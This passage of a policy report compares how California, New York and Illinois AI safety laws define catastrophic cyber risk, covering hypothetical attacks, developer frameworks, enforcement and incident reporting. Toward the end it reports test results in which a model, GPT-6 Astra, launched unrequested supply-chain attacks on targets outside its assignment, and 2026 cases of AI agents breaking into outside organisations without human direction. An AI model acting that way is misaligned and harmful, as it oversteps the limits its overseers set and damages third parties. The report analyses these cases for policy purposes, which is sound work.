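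SB 53's version adds little to the rest of its definition, which already requires the developer's activities to materially contribute to the harm, but it does make clear that a company isn't responsible merely because its model was part of the system.

### The catch-all and national security

From the start, SB 1047 also covered other threats "of comparable severity" to the listed harms. By June the bill referred to "grave threats", which the committee's amendments changed to "grave harms".

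In its July letter, Anthropic asked legislators to remove this "vague catch-all" and to clarify that the definition excluded military or intelligence operations "in line with the national security objectives of the United States". It argued that a company shouldn't be liable when the government lawfully used force. It accepted that people could reasonably debate military uses of AI, but thought the debate belonged at the federal level.

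Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's proposals, but the enrolled bill kept the catch-all and had no exclusion for national security. On August 21 the company wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. This second letter, Anthropic's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists remaining concerns, including audits, court orders before any harm, incident reporting and whistleblowers. It doesn't repeat either request about the harm definition, both of which Anthropic had put under "minor changes" in July, so they may not have mattered much to the company.

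OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 that August and cited national security, but it mainly argued that Congress rather than the states should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter didn't criticise any specific provision of the bill.

SB 53 has no catch-all and excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", as Anthropic had asked in 2024. The catch-all was already missing from the July 2025 summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The federal exclusion appears among the later concessions to opponents, but the committee doesn't name the group that requested it.

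SB 53's exclusion differs slightly from the one Anthropic proposed. It covers all federal agencies, so it would apply to an FBI investigation as well as a military operation. It also requires the activity to be lawful, whereas Anthropic's proposal referred to national security objectives. It does not cover state police, allied governments or private companies that hack back at their attackers.

For cyberattacks, a federal exclusion matters more in SB 53 than it would have in SB 1047. If the US military had used a model's instructions to disable an enemy's power grid, SB 1047's cyberattack provision wouldn't have applied, because the effects would have been outside California. SB 53 has no geographic limit, so without the exclusion an unsupervised military attack on a foreign grid could count.

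The exclusion probably wouldn't protect a developer if a government hacking tool fell into criminal hands. NotPetya spread partly through a leaked tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. If a frontier model built and ran such a tool for the agency, SB 53 would exclude the agency's lawful use, but a thief's later use would not be federal activity.

### Three requests

The following examples show how the limits work together. In each one, the user works with a model as capable as the best human hackers, and any resulting harm is large enough to count.

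#### Explaining a published vulnerability

A user asks the model to explain a flaw in widely used server software. The vendor has announced the flaw and released a fix, but many organisations, including some water and power companies, haven't installed it.

If a model describes a flaw and recommends a fix, it gives no precise instructions for an attack, so SB 1047's cyberattack provision doesn't apply. If it also explains how to exploit the flaw, but clear guides are already online, the public-information exclusion applies. But if the manufacturer has released only a brief notice and the model works out how to carry out the attack, the method isn't public. The instructions could then count if someone used them to attack critical infrastructure and couldn't have done so without them.

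Under SB 53, a model that only explains things to a hacker has not carried out a cyberattack, so it doesn't matter whether the information was public.

#### Helping an authorised security test

A power company hires a tester to look for weaknesses in its network, and the tester asks the model for detailed guidance. The model's instructions are precise and the target is critical infrastructure, but a test with the owner's permission is arguably not a cyberattack, and if it goes well it causes no serious harm.

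Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 has an exclusion for security research. Under SB 1047, that would have mattered when the developer decided whether to release the model. A model that helps a real tester will probably also help a criminal posing as one, and it usually can't check which one is asking. The developer would have had to take reasonable care over this risk, for example by giving the most detailed help only to security firms whose identity it had verified.

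Under SB 53, a model's help falls outside the definition when a person closely directs it, whether that person is the tester or a criminal. The help could count if the tester let the model run unattended and it moved from the power company's network into other companies' systems, because nobody would be supervising it and the power company's permission wouldn't cover those systems.

#### Planning an attack on a utility

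A user tells the model that he wants to cut off a California city's water. The model writes a detailed plan for attacking the city's water utility, and the user carries out every step himself.

SB 1047's wording about precise instructions fits this case best. The target is critical infrastructure, and the public-information exclusion wouldn't apply to a plan written for one utility, even if the model drew on public documents. The developer's best remaining argument would be about causation. That argument would be weak if the user was an amateur, but much stronger if he belonged to an experienced team that had already broken into similar utilities without a model.

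SB 53 does not cover the plan, no matter how detailed it is or how many people the attack hurts, because a human conducts the attack. The same attack could count if the user gave the plan back to the model and told it to carry it out alone.

### Which limits still matter for cyberattacks?

SB 53 uses the autonomy condition to settle most of the cases for which SB 1047 used several tests, so a developer assessing cyber risk under SB 53 rarely needs to consider how precise a model's instructions are or whether a beginner could find them online.

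Developers could still try to apply the public-information exclusion to attacks that a model conducts alone. A model acts on a computer by producing text, including commands, and many of those commands run well-known public tools. GTG-1002, for instance, relied mostly on tools that anyone could download. A developer might therefore argue that the harm came from public information. This argument seems weak because the danger lies in a model using the tools against a real network thousands of times without help, rather than in the information itself.

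The rules on contribution are more likely to cause disputes. An automated attack may involve several models from different companies, with one choosing targets, another writing code and a third summarising the results. If the attack causes a billion dollars in damage, each company will say that its model's part was immaterial. SB 53 doesn't require a model to be the main cause, so more than one company could be responsible. A model that only wrote summaries, however, probably wouldn't count.

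SB 53 may not cover an attack that a frontier model plans and a small non-frontier model carries out with no human watching. The attack is unsupervised, but SB 53 requires the frontier model itself to engage in the cyberattack, and here the frontier model has arguably only given advice. SB 1047's cyber limb covered precise instructions without specifying who had to receive them, so it could have applied whether the instructions went to a person or another machine.

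## Why did New York and Illinois adopt California's wording?

New York adopted SB 53's definition because Governor Hochul insisted on basing the RAISE Act on California's text. Illinois adopted it because its legislators wanted a common standard across large states, which the major developers also preferred. No one in either state seems to have argued publicly about the cyberattack part of the definition.

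### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, California's SB 53 was still a bill. By December it was law, and the tech industry was lobbying New York to adopt it instead, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC, argued that matching laws in the two states would create "a national standard, which is what the country needs". The RAISE Act's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, regarded California's law as a minimum and wanted a stronger one.

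A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but can't edit it. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, explains that she can send legislators a "redline", a copy marked up with the changes she wants, and then negotiate with them. Any changes they agree on go into a chapter amendment. She can use the threat of a veto as leverage, but none of her wording becomes law unless the legislature votes for it.

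Hochul sent her redline on December 9, ten days before her deadline, replacing the whole act with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* relied on anonymous sources for this, but City & State and Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirm the resemblance from the document itself. Legislative leaders took the proposal as a final offer and refused to accept a straight copy, so a veto looked likely for a few days.

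The final deal was a compromise built on California's text.

| | RAISE Act as passed | Hochul's proposal | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | "Critical harm" | SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | SB 53's "catastrophic risk" |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
| Which developers have the most duties | Those spending over $100 million on training | Those with over $500 million in revenue | Those with over $500 million in revenue |
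| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety plan | A safety and security protocol | How the developer "approaches" risks | How the developer "handles" risks, "in detail" |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors also won a new office with the power to make rules, housed in the state's Department of Financial Services. Bores said the result "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

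They regained nothing on the harm definition, and it's not clear that they tried. City & State, Lapowsky and Dayen all describe the disputed points without mentioning cyberattacks. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, covers frameworks, incident reports and the new office but not the definition. New York seems to have adopted the cyberattack part of the definition with the rest of the California text, without a separate decision, though the private negotiations may have covered it.

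Hochul's reasons are also uncertain. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. That same week, Leading the Future, a political group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an ad attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the group had scared the governor. But Bores had also held a fundraiser for her, which raised $250,000, and her spokesperson denied that donations influenced her decisions.

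Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, so Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. This suggests that Hochul valued matching California for its own sake, or found it easiest to start from a finished text.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's law while asking for federal legislation, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025).

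### What New York lost and gained on cyberattacks

The main provision New York lost was the release ban, which would have applied to a model whose ability to hack without supervision created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The new harm definition is broader than the old one in some ways and narrower in others. The examples below show how each would probably treat four attacks.

| Attack | June 2025 definition | 2026 definition |
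|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised model floods a city's emergency call system with traffic, and 70 people suffer serious injuries because help arrives late | Doesn't count, because fewer than 100 people are hurt | Counts |
| An unsupervised model breaks into 300 pension funds over a year and steals $4 million from each | Counts | Probably doesn't count, because each theft looks like a separate incident |
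| A hacker watches a model wipe a bank's records, causing $2 billion in damage, but never steps in | Probably counts | Probably doesn't count, because the hacker is supervising |
| An unsupervised model collects leaked passwords and passes them to a gang, which uses them to shut down hospitals, and 120 patients suffer serious harm | Possibly counts, as aiding a crime | Probably doesn't count, because the gang carries out the attack |

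The clearest gain is the word "cyberattack", because New York's attorney general does not have to match a model's conduct to an offence in the penal law. The casualty threshold is also lower, and the definition adds a separate category for models that evade their developer's or user's control. This category does not require the model to act autonomously, so it could cover an attack by an escaped model even if someone was watching.

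By adopting California's wording, New York lost little coverage of models that help human hackers, because its June text had no equivalent of SB 1047's clause on precise instructions. The cyber-relevant part of neither definition would have covered a model that coached a hacker through an attack on a power company. The June text's aiding provision applied only to models that acted without meaningful human intervention.

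The gains and losses from the new definition were therefore roughly equal for cyberattacks, and the change mattered less than losing the release ban. The new definition covers single attacks by unsupervised models better, but it covers long campaigns and supervised attacks worse.

### Is New York's threshold 50 people or 100?

Law firms have published conflicting thresholds for New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's article gives 100 people, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by Wiley Rein, gives "more than fifty people". Morrison Foerster says the amended act and SB 53 use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

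The definition now in force in New York, section 1420(3) of the General Business Law, sets the threshold at "more than fifty people", according to the official text of S 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026).

The figure of 100 was correct for the text Hochul signed in December 2025. It also appears in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, which describes the June version. Chapter amendments caused the confusion, because for three months the enacted text was one that Hochul and the legislature had already agreed to replace.

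Davis Wright Tremaine warned readers in an update that the legislature was about to make significant changes, but its article describes a combination of provisions that no version of the act contained. It combines the original harm definition and spending test with the penalties and new office from the December deal. It also lists a yearly independent audit, which the legislature had removed before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

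Even the summaries that give the right figure can mislead readers about cyberattacks. Wiley Rein's note paraphrases the autonomy condition as "no human oversight", leaving out the word "meaningful". That word probably keeps an attack within the law even if a person gave it token approval.

### Illinois copies the definition and adds audits

Illinois's legislators drew on both California's and New York's enacted laws for SB 315. The bill has New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, penalties and requirement that large developers file disclosure statements. It also has California's whistleblower protections and its weaker wording about how a developer "approaches" risks, without the "in detail" that New York's sponsors had won. California's and New York's definitions of harm were the same by then, so the legislators had only one enacted wording to choose from.

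That definition appears in full in the text the Senate passed on May 21, 2026. Dougherty's account of the signed law matches the Senate text on the casualty figure and penalties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) matches it on the penalties and the audit's start date. Neither mentions a change to the definition. A late change is therefore unlikely, but anyone relying on the exact wording should check the published act.

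Developers encouraged Illinois to follow the other states. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks". She thought this could set a national direction, though OpenAI still preferred federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

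The main dispute in Illinois was over yearly independent audits. TechNet, an industry group, complained in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators kept the audits, although SB 53 and the RAISE Act had each included an audit requirement that was later removed.

Copying California's definition probably let the Illinois bill's supporters concentrate on audits, because developers were already preparing documents under that definition and had little reason to fight over it. This is an inference, since Dougherty doesn't report that anyone planned it this way.

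The audits won't fill the gap on AI help to human hackers. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that an auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass and still release something risky. The act requires the framework to address catastrophic risks, which don't include human-directed hacking.

Some of the bill's supporters may have thought it covered more. At the signing, its House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, justified the law partly by saying that people had already seen AI systems "utilized to attack a municipal water and drainage utility". If a person directed that attack, it's the kind of attack the definition leaves out, however much damage it does. Dougherty's article also mentions cyberattacks alongside weapons as something a model might help users with, but under the act such help counts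 only for weapons. (It also gives the damage threshold as $1 million rather than $1 billion.)

### Pressure from the federal government

On December 11, 2025, two days after Hochul's redline, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order relies on a litigation task force in the Justice Department. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, federal lawyers could argue that a state law regulates interstate commerce, that federal rules override it, or that it violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to publish information.

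An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or valid federal law, and attempts to block state AI laws in Congress failed in 2025. Hochul signed New York's final text more than three months after the order. In April 2026, Wiley Rein wrote that the administration was still promoting federal legislation to replace the states' "fragmented patchwork".

Matching laws partly address that complaint, because three states with the same definition are harder to describe as discordant. The order objected to "50 discordant" state standards, and Leading the Future had attacked the RAISE Act in similar terms. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

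Adopting California's wording offers only limited protection. The law firm Wiley Rein still called New York's amended act "another unique state standard", mainly because of its reporting deadline. A federal challenge based on interstate commerce or free speech could also still succeed even if several states had passed the same law.

New York and Illinois have both prepared for federal rules. New York's office may let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois allows an equivalent federal standard to substitute for the whole act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits.

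Dayen instead warns that if states copy a law the industry helped to weaken, companies may get most of what they want without a federal ban on state laws. Lapowsky writes that some people had already suggested SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. If Congress did so without changing the definition, the limits of its cyberattack clause would apply nationwide.

### Is a common definition worth a shared gap?

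Uniform wording is practical because a developer can assess its models once and use the results in every state. This matters more for the harm definition than for a reporting deadline, because testing what a model can do takes experts and time, while meeting a shorter deadline mostly takes organisation.

However, a broader definition in New York would have given developers more work without creating conflicting duties. A developer that assessed how much its model helped human hackers could include the results in the same published framework and still comply with California's law. The most awkward case would be a public statement that a model poses "no catastrophic risk", which might be true under one state's definition and misleading under another's. The developer could avoid this by specifying which definition it meant.

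States also do not need identical laws to create a national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 40 per cent of the American AI market but only about 20 per cent of the population. Davis Wright Tremaine says the three laws set a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide. For the same reason, one large state with a stricter definition could influence how developers assess models for the whole country.

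A copy of California's law may add little if developers already have to comply there. Lapowsky describes the redline as largely redundant and says the main difference is that New York's attorney general could also punish violations. A second enforcer is still worth having, especially if California's attorney general is reluctant to sue companies based in the state. Copies would also keep the duties in place if California repealed its law.

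The best defence of the common wording is political. Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act if legislators had refused to start from SB 53, leaving New York with no law. In Illinois, using a familiar text helped the bill win the developers' support and almost every vote.

By copying California's definition, New York and Illinois also copied a weakness in it. A hacker who uses a model to black out Buffalo or Chicago, but closely supervises every step, falls outside the cyber limb, as he would in Los Angeles. The copied text also didn't take account of new evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic described the GTG-1002 campaign, in which people supervised an AI system's attacks. This was too late for SB 53, but it was a month before Hochul's redline and six months before Illinois passed its law. Both states still adopted the autonomy condition unchanged.

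The gap may also be harder to close now. A legislature that broadens its definition would give up the uniformity that helped the law pass, and all three states would have to amend their laws to close the gap completely.

New York could also act through its new office, which can require developers to report or publish more information to promote safety and transparency, according to MultiState. The office might use this power to require developers to report how much a model helps human hackers, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could object that the office was using a rule to get around the limits the legislature set, and it isn't clear who would win.

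In May 2026, Gounardes proposed a stronger law that would have the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). This could restore some of the strength of the original RAISE Act, whose release ban also depended on unreasonable risk. But a summary of the bill mentions no new definition of "catastrophic risk", so the stricter standards would presumably still not cover help to a human hacker.

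## What must developers do about cyber risks that meet the definition?

The three enacted laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and be truthful about the risks and the plan. By contrast, SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Suppose that a month before launching a new model, a company discovers that the model can take over well-defended networks without supervision. Its staff conclude that someone could foreseeably use the model to shut down much of California's power supply and cause enough damage to pass every threshold.

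### When the developer could not have released the model

California's enrolled SB 1047 would have required the developer to take reasonable care to add safeguards. While an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

The word "unreasonable" could have allowed a company to release a model with good safeguards. A court would have judged whether the company took reasonable care by considering the quality of its safety plan, how closely it followed the plan, how thoroughly it investigated the risk, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. If the plan was weaker than its competitors' plans, the court could have found that the company failed to take reasonable care even if it followed the plan fully.

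SB 1047 would also have required the company to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance every year. From 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked each year whether the company was complying with the law, including the requirements for safeguards and paperwork and the release ban.

The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 had a similar release ban but no audit.

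### What the enacted laws require instead

*California SB 53* (2025) allows the company to release the model. By launch day, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also meet its own framework's requirements for a model this capable.

Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company needs the agreement of the state's new office to use a different schedule.

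The public may learn little about the cyber tests, because SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. Some redaction is sensible, since a detailed account of how the model broke into a test network could help criminals. The developer must usually describe and justify what it removed, and keep the full version for five years.

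| Text | Release ban | Independent audit | Maximum civil penalty | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as enrolled | Yes | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | None (vetoed) |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Yes | No | $10 million, then $30 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
| SB 53 | No | No | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
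| SB 315 | No | Yearly from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

For a model trained with $500 million of computing, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's penalty is much smaller, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, but it can apply to a missing document or a broken promise even if nobody was hurt.

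SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The act also prohibits smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty for doing so.

In New York and Illinois, large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership and contact details rather than the model's abilities. Missing or false statements can cost $1,000 a day.

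Illinois's audits are the largest addition to California's model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor must have experience in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins add that the auditor must describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the original.

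An auditor would therefore notice if a company promised to test whether its model could attack a network on its own and then skipped the test.

### Turning the definition into a test

SB 53 leaves it to each large developer to set the thresholds for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and doesn't specify a test or a passing score.

A developer might begin with a scenario, such as a model that spreads destructive code through a software update without human supervision. The developer might then list the abilities the model would need: finding an unknown flaw, writing code that exploits it, avoiding detection and working for days. The last steps might be to choose a test for each ability and decide which results should trigger safeguards.

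OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes such a process. The company sets the relevant performance levels in advance and uses tests as proxies for dangerous abilities. A low score can help rule out an ability. Because a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, OpenAI also consults experts and uses more expensive outside tests. It treats one-time test results as a lower limit on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

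In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "alert thresholds" are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains why cyber thresholds are hard to set. New flaws appear and defenders fix old ones, so an ability that is advanced today may later be ordinary defensive practice. A threshold written into law could soon apply to every new model or to none of the models that matter.

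A developer could also use this flexibility to set its threshold too high. For example, it could decide to act only if its model could black out the whole country unaided. The attorney general could object that a model capable of blacking out one city could also pose a catastrophic risk, so the framework doesn't do what the act requires. A court would then have to judge a technical threshold without any standard in the statute.

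In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee proposed requiring developers to disclose when a threshold had been crossed, but the enacted law does not include this requirement. An honest summary of the assessment results should normally reveal a crossed threshold, but the developer decides how prominently to report it.

### How three companies define cyber risk

OpenAI's framework covers the risk of "enabling" large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making it easier for malicious people to carry them out. It has three tiers:

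- In tier 1, the model offers no more help than public resources, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack.
- In tier 2, it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
- In tier 3, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high-level desired goal".

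Tier 3 is closest to SB 53's definition because a person who only sets the goal is probably not exercising meaningful oversight. Tier 2 goes further than the statute because it can apply to a model that makes a small gang much more effective, even if the gang approves every step.

That broader coverage doesn't come from California's definition. OpenAI uses the same document to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its description of cyber risk closely follows the code's, which includes enabling attacks on critical infrastructure. The two higher tiers closely match the "High" and "Critical" levels in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which came out before SB 53 became law.

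Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with SB 53. In its announcement, Anthropic lists cyber offence among the risks it assesses, without limiting it to unsupervised attacks. It also describes a tiered system for evaluating models but doesn't set out the tiers.

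Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate, voluntary document. The thresholds Anthropic lists in it include chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. So the company's cyber commitments are in the document that California can enforce.

Google DeepMind has one framework rather than separate voluntary and legal ones. It defines cyber risk as models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack", which plainly covers help to humans. Under the September 2025 edition, a model reached the critical level if it could provide enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The April 2026 edition added lower levels that trigger earlier action for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for cyberattacks.

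When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This makes some sense because blocking one model achieves less if criminals can use another. But one careless company's release could then give Google a reason to relax its own safeguards. SB 53 doesn't prevent this because it sets no level of acceptable risk.

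*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes Google's single framework but criticises its limited outside accountability. Google doesn't specify when it will involve outside experts or who inside the company can block a release.

OpenAI's and Google's frameworks are broader than the statute in covering help to human attackers. Both are also stricter about release. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and Google requires an acceptable level of risk before external deployment, though each company decides what level is acceptable.

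### Can California enforce the broader promises?

SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If OpenAI promised in its framework to limit how much a model helps human hackers and then didn't, the attorney general could argue that it had violated the law, even though such help is outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's best reply would be that the act defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so promises about other risks may appear in the same document without being part of the legal framework. The attorney general could answer that OpenAI calls the whole document its framework under SB 53, and that the tests and safeguards for supervised attacks largely overlap with those for unsupervised ones. The attorney general's reading seems better for those shared measures, but weaker for a promise that concerns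 only human hackers.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not following its own safety framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had treated this coding model as High risk for cybersecurity. The group claimed that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model misbehaving, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

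The dispute was about how OpenAI worded its framework, not whether the launch was safe. A company that writes a vague framework is harder to penalise than one that makes precise commitments.

The definition also affects which employees are protected when they raise concerns. SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An employee worried only that a model could help human hackers might not qualify on that ground. She could still qualify by reporting that the company had broken its framework, and California's general whistleblower law might also protect her.

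### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1 it designated Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines the Critical level in essentially the same way as tier 3, so the level concerns what a model can do with little or no human involvement.

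The table separates OpenAI's decisions from what California law required.

| What OpenAI did | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|
| Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in August | Not directly |
| Assessed Astra against its cyber threshold | Yes, because it must have thresholds and follow its framework |
| Announced the Critical designation before launch | No, but a summary of its assessment results was due by launch |
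| Limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September | Not directly, but its framework barred deployment if the remaining risk was too high |
| Made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests | As above |

The summary was due by September 3 because, under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party for use. The law exempts access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, so giving Astra to outside testers earlier would not necessarily have triggered the duty.

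The April 2025 Preparedness Framework went further than SB 53 by requiring OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. California may therefore be unable to enforce the promise to stop development, although it could still act if OpenAI misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

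A Critical designation also doesn't prove that Astra poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The designation is about what the model can do, while the law's definition requires a foreseeable and material risk of a sufficiently large harm. OpenAI could argue that its safeguards make such harm too unlikely to meet that definition. However, SB 53 requires thresholds for capabilities that "could" pose a catastrophic risk and treats safeguards as the next step, so a developer shouldn't skip the assessment because it expects its safeguards to work.

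Some evidence suggests that Astra might attack without supervision. The Next Web reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. Such attacks are the kind of conduct the autonomy condition describes, though the test doesn't show how often the released version would carry them out.

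Under SB 1047, the state could have asked a judge to stop Astra's release if the attorney general thought an unreasonable risk remained despite OpenAI's restrictions. The state could also have considered whether Astra would give human hackers precise instructions for attacking infrastructure. Under SB 53, the state can ask whether OpenAI followed its framework and described the risk honestly.

### Does SB 53 make a developer reduce a risk it has found?

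Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty to mitigate it. The group says a company could even publish a framework that amounted to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". It also complains that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

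The first criticism is mostly right. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" mitigation, but doesn't set a minimum. In its findings, the legislature describes the act's purpose as transparency and says safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

The do-nothing framework is a less convincing example. The act's definition of a framework includes mitigation, so the attorney general could argue that a document with no mitigation isn't a framework. That argument is slightly stronger in New York, which requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" mitigation. A company that promised a few weak safeguards would be much harder to challenge.

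When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it emphasised that developers would have to keep the commitments in their frameworks or face penalties. It later argued that the law prevents companies from quietly abandoning those commitments as models improve or competition increases.

A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently drop a cyber safeguard, release the model the next day and publish the justification three weeks later. The act doesn't require the justification to be a good one, though public criticism might deter a company that sells to banks and governments.

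SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws in place, so someone harmed by an attack could still sue for negligence. A published assessment showing that the company knew of the danger could be useful evidence, but the victim would still have to prove that the company owed a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the harm.

From 2028, Illinois's audits will partly address the complaint about verification. Two California bills also concern independent checks. The spring 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct.

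The 2025 versions of AB 1405 and SB 813 did not change SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk or require large frontier developers to reduce the risks they found. AB 1405 regulated auditors but did not require frontier developers to hire them. SB 813 could have rewarded stronger safeguards, but certification was voluntary. Both bills could still be amended in 2026, so a developer relying on this comparison would need to check their final wording and whether they became law.

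Anthropic has since called for more than SB 53 requires. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes that developers be required to show how they have mitigated catastrophic risks, including those from offensive cyber operations, and answer to a government agency with power to act. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the agency could stop a release. SB 1047 would also have given the government control over dangerous releases, but through the courts.

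## Would the AI break-ins of 2026 have to be reported?

The 2026 break-ins probably would not have to be reported, even though AI agents broke into outside organisations without human direction, which is the conduct the autonomy condition describes. SB 53, the only one of the three laws in force that year, requires a report only if an incident caused certain kinds of harm or a model dangerously deceived its developer. California officials concluded that the best-known break-in didn't qualify, but the deception test makes that conclusion less certain.

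### The four kinds of critical safety incident

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- **Materialised risk:** there is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
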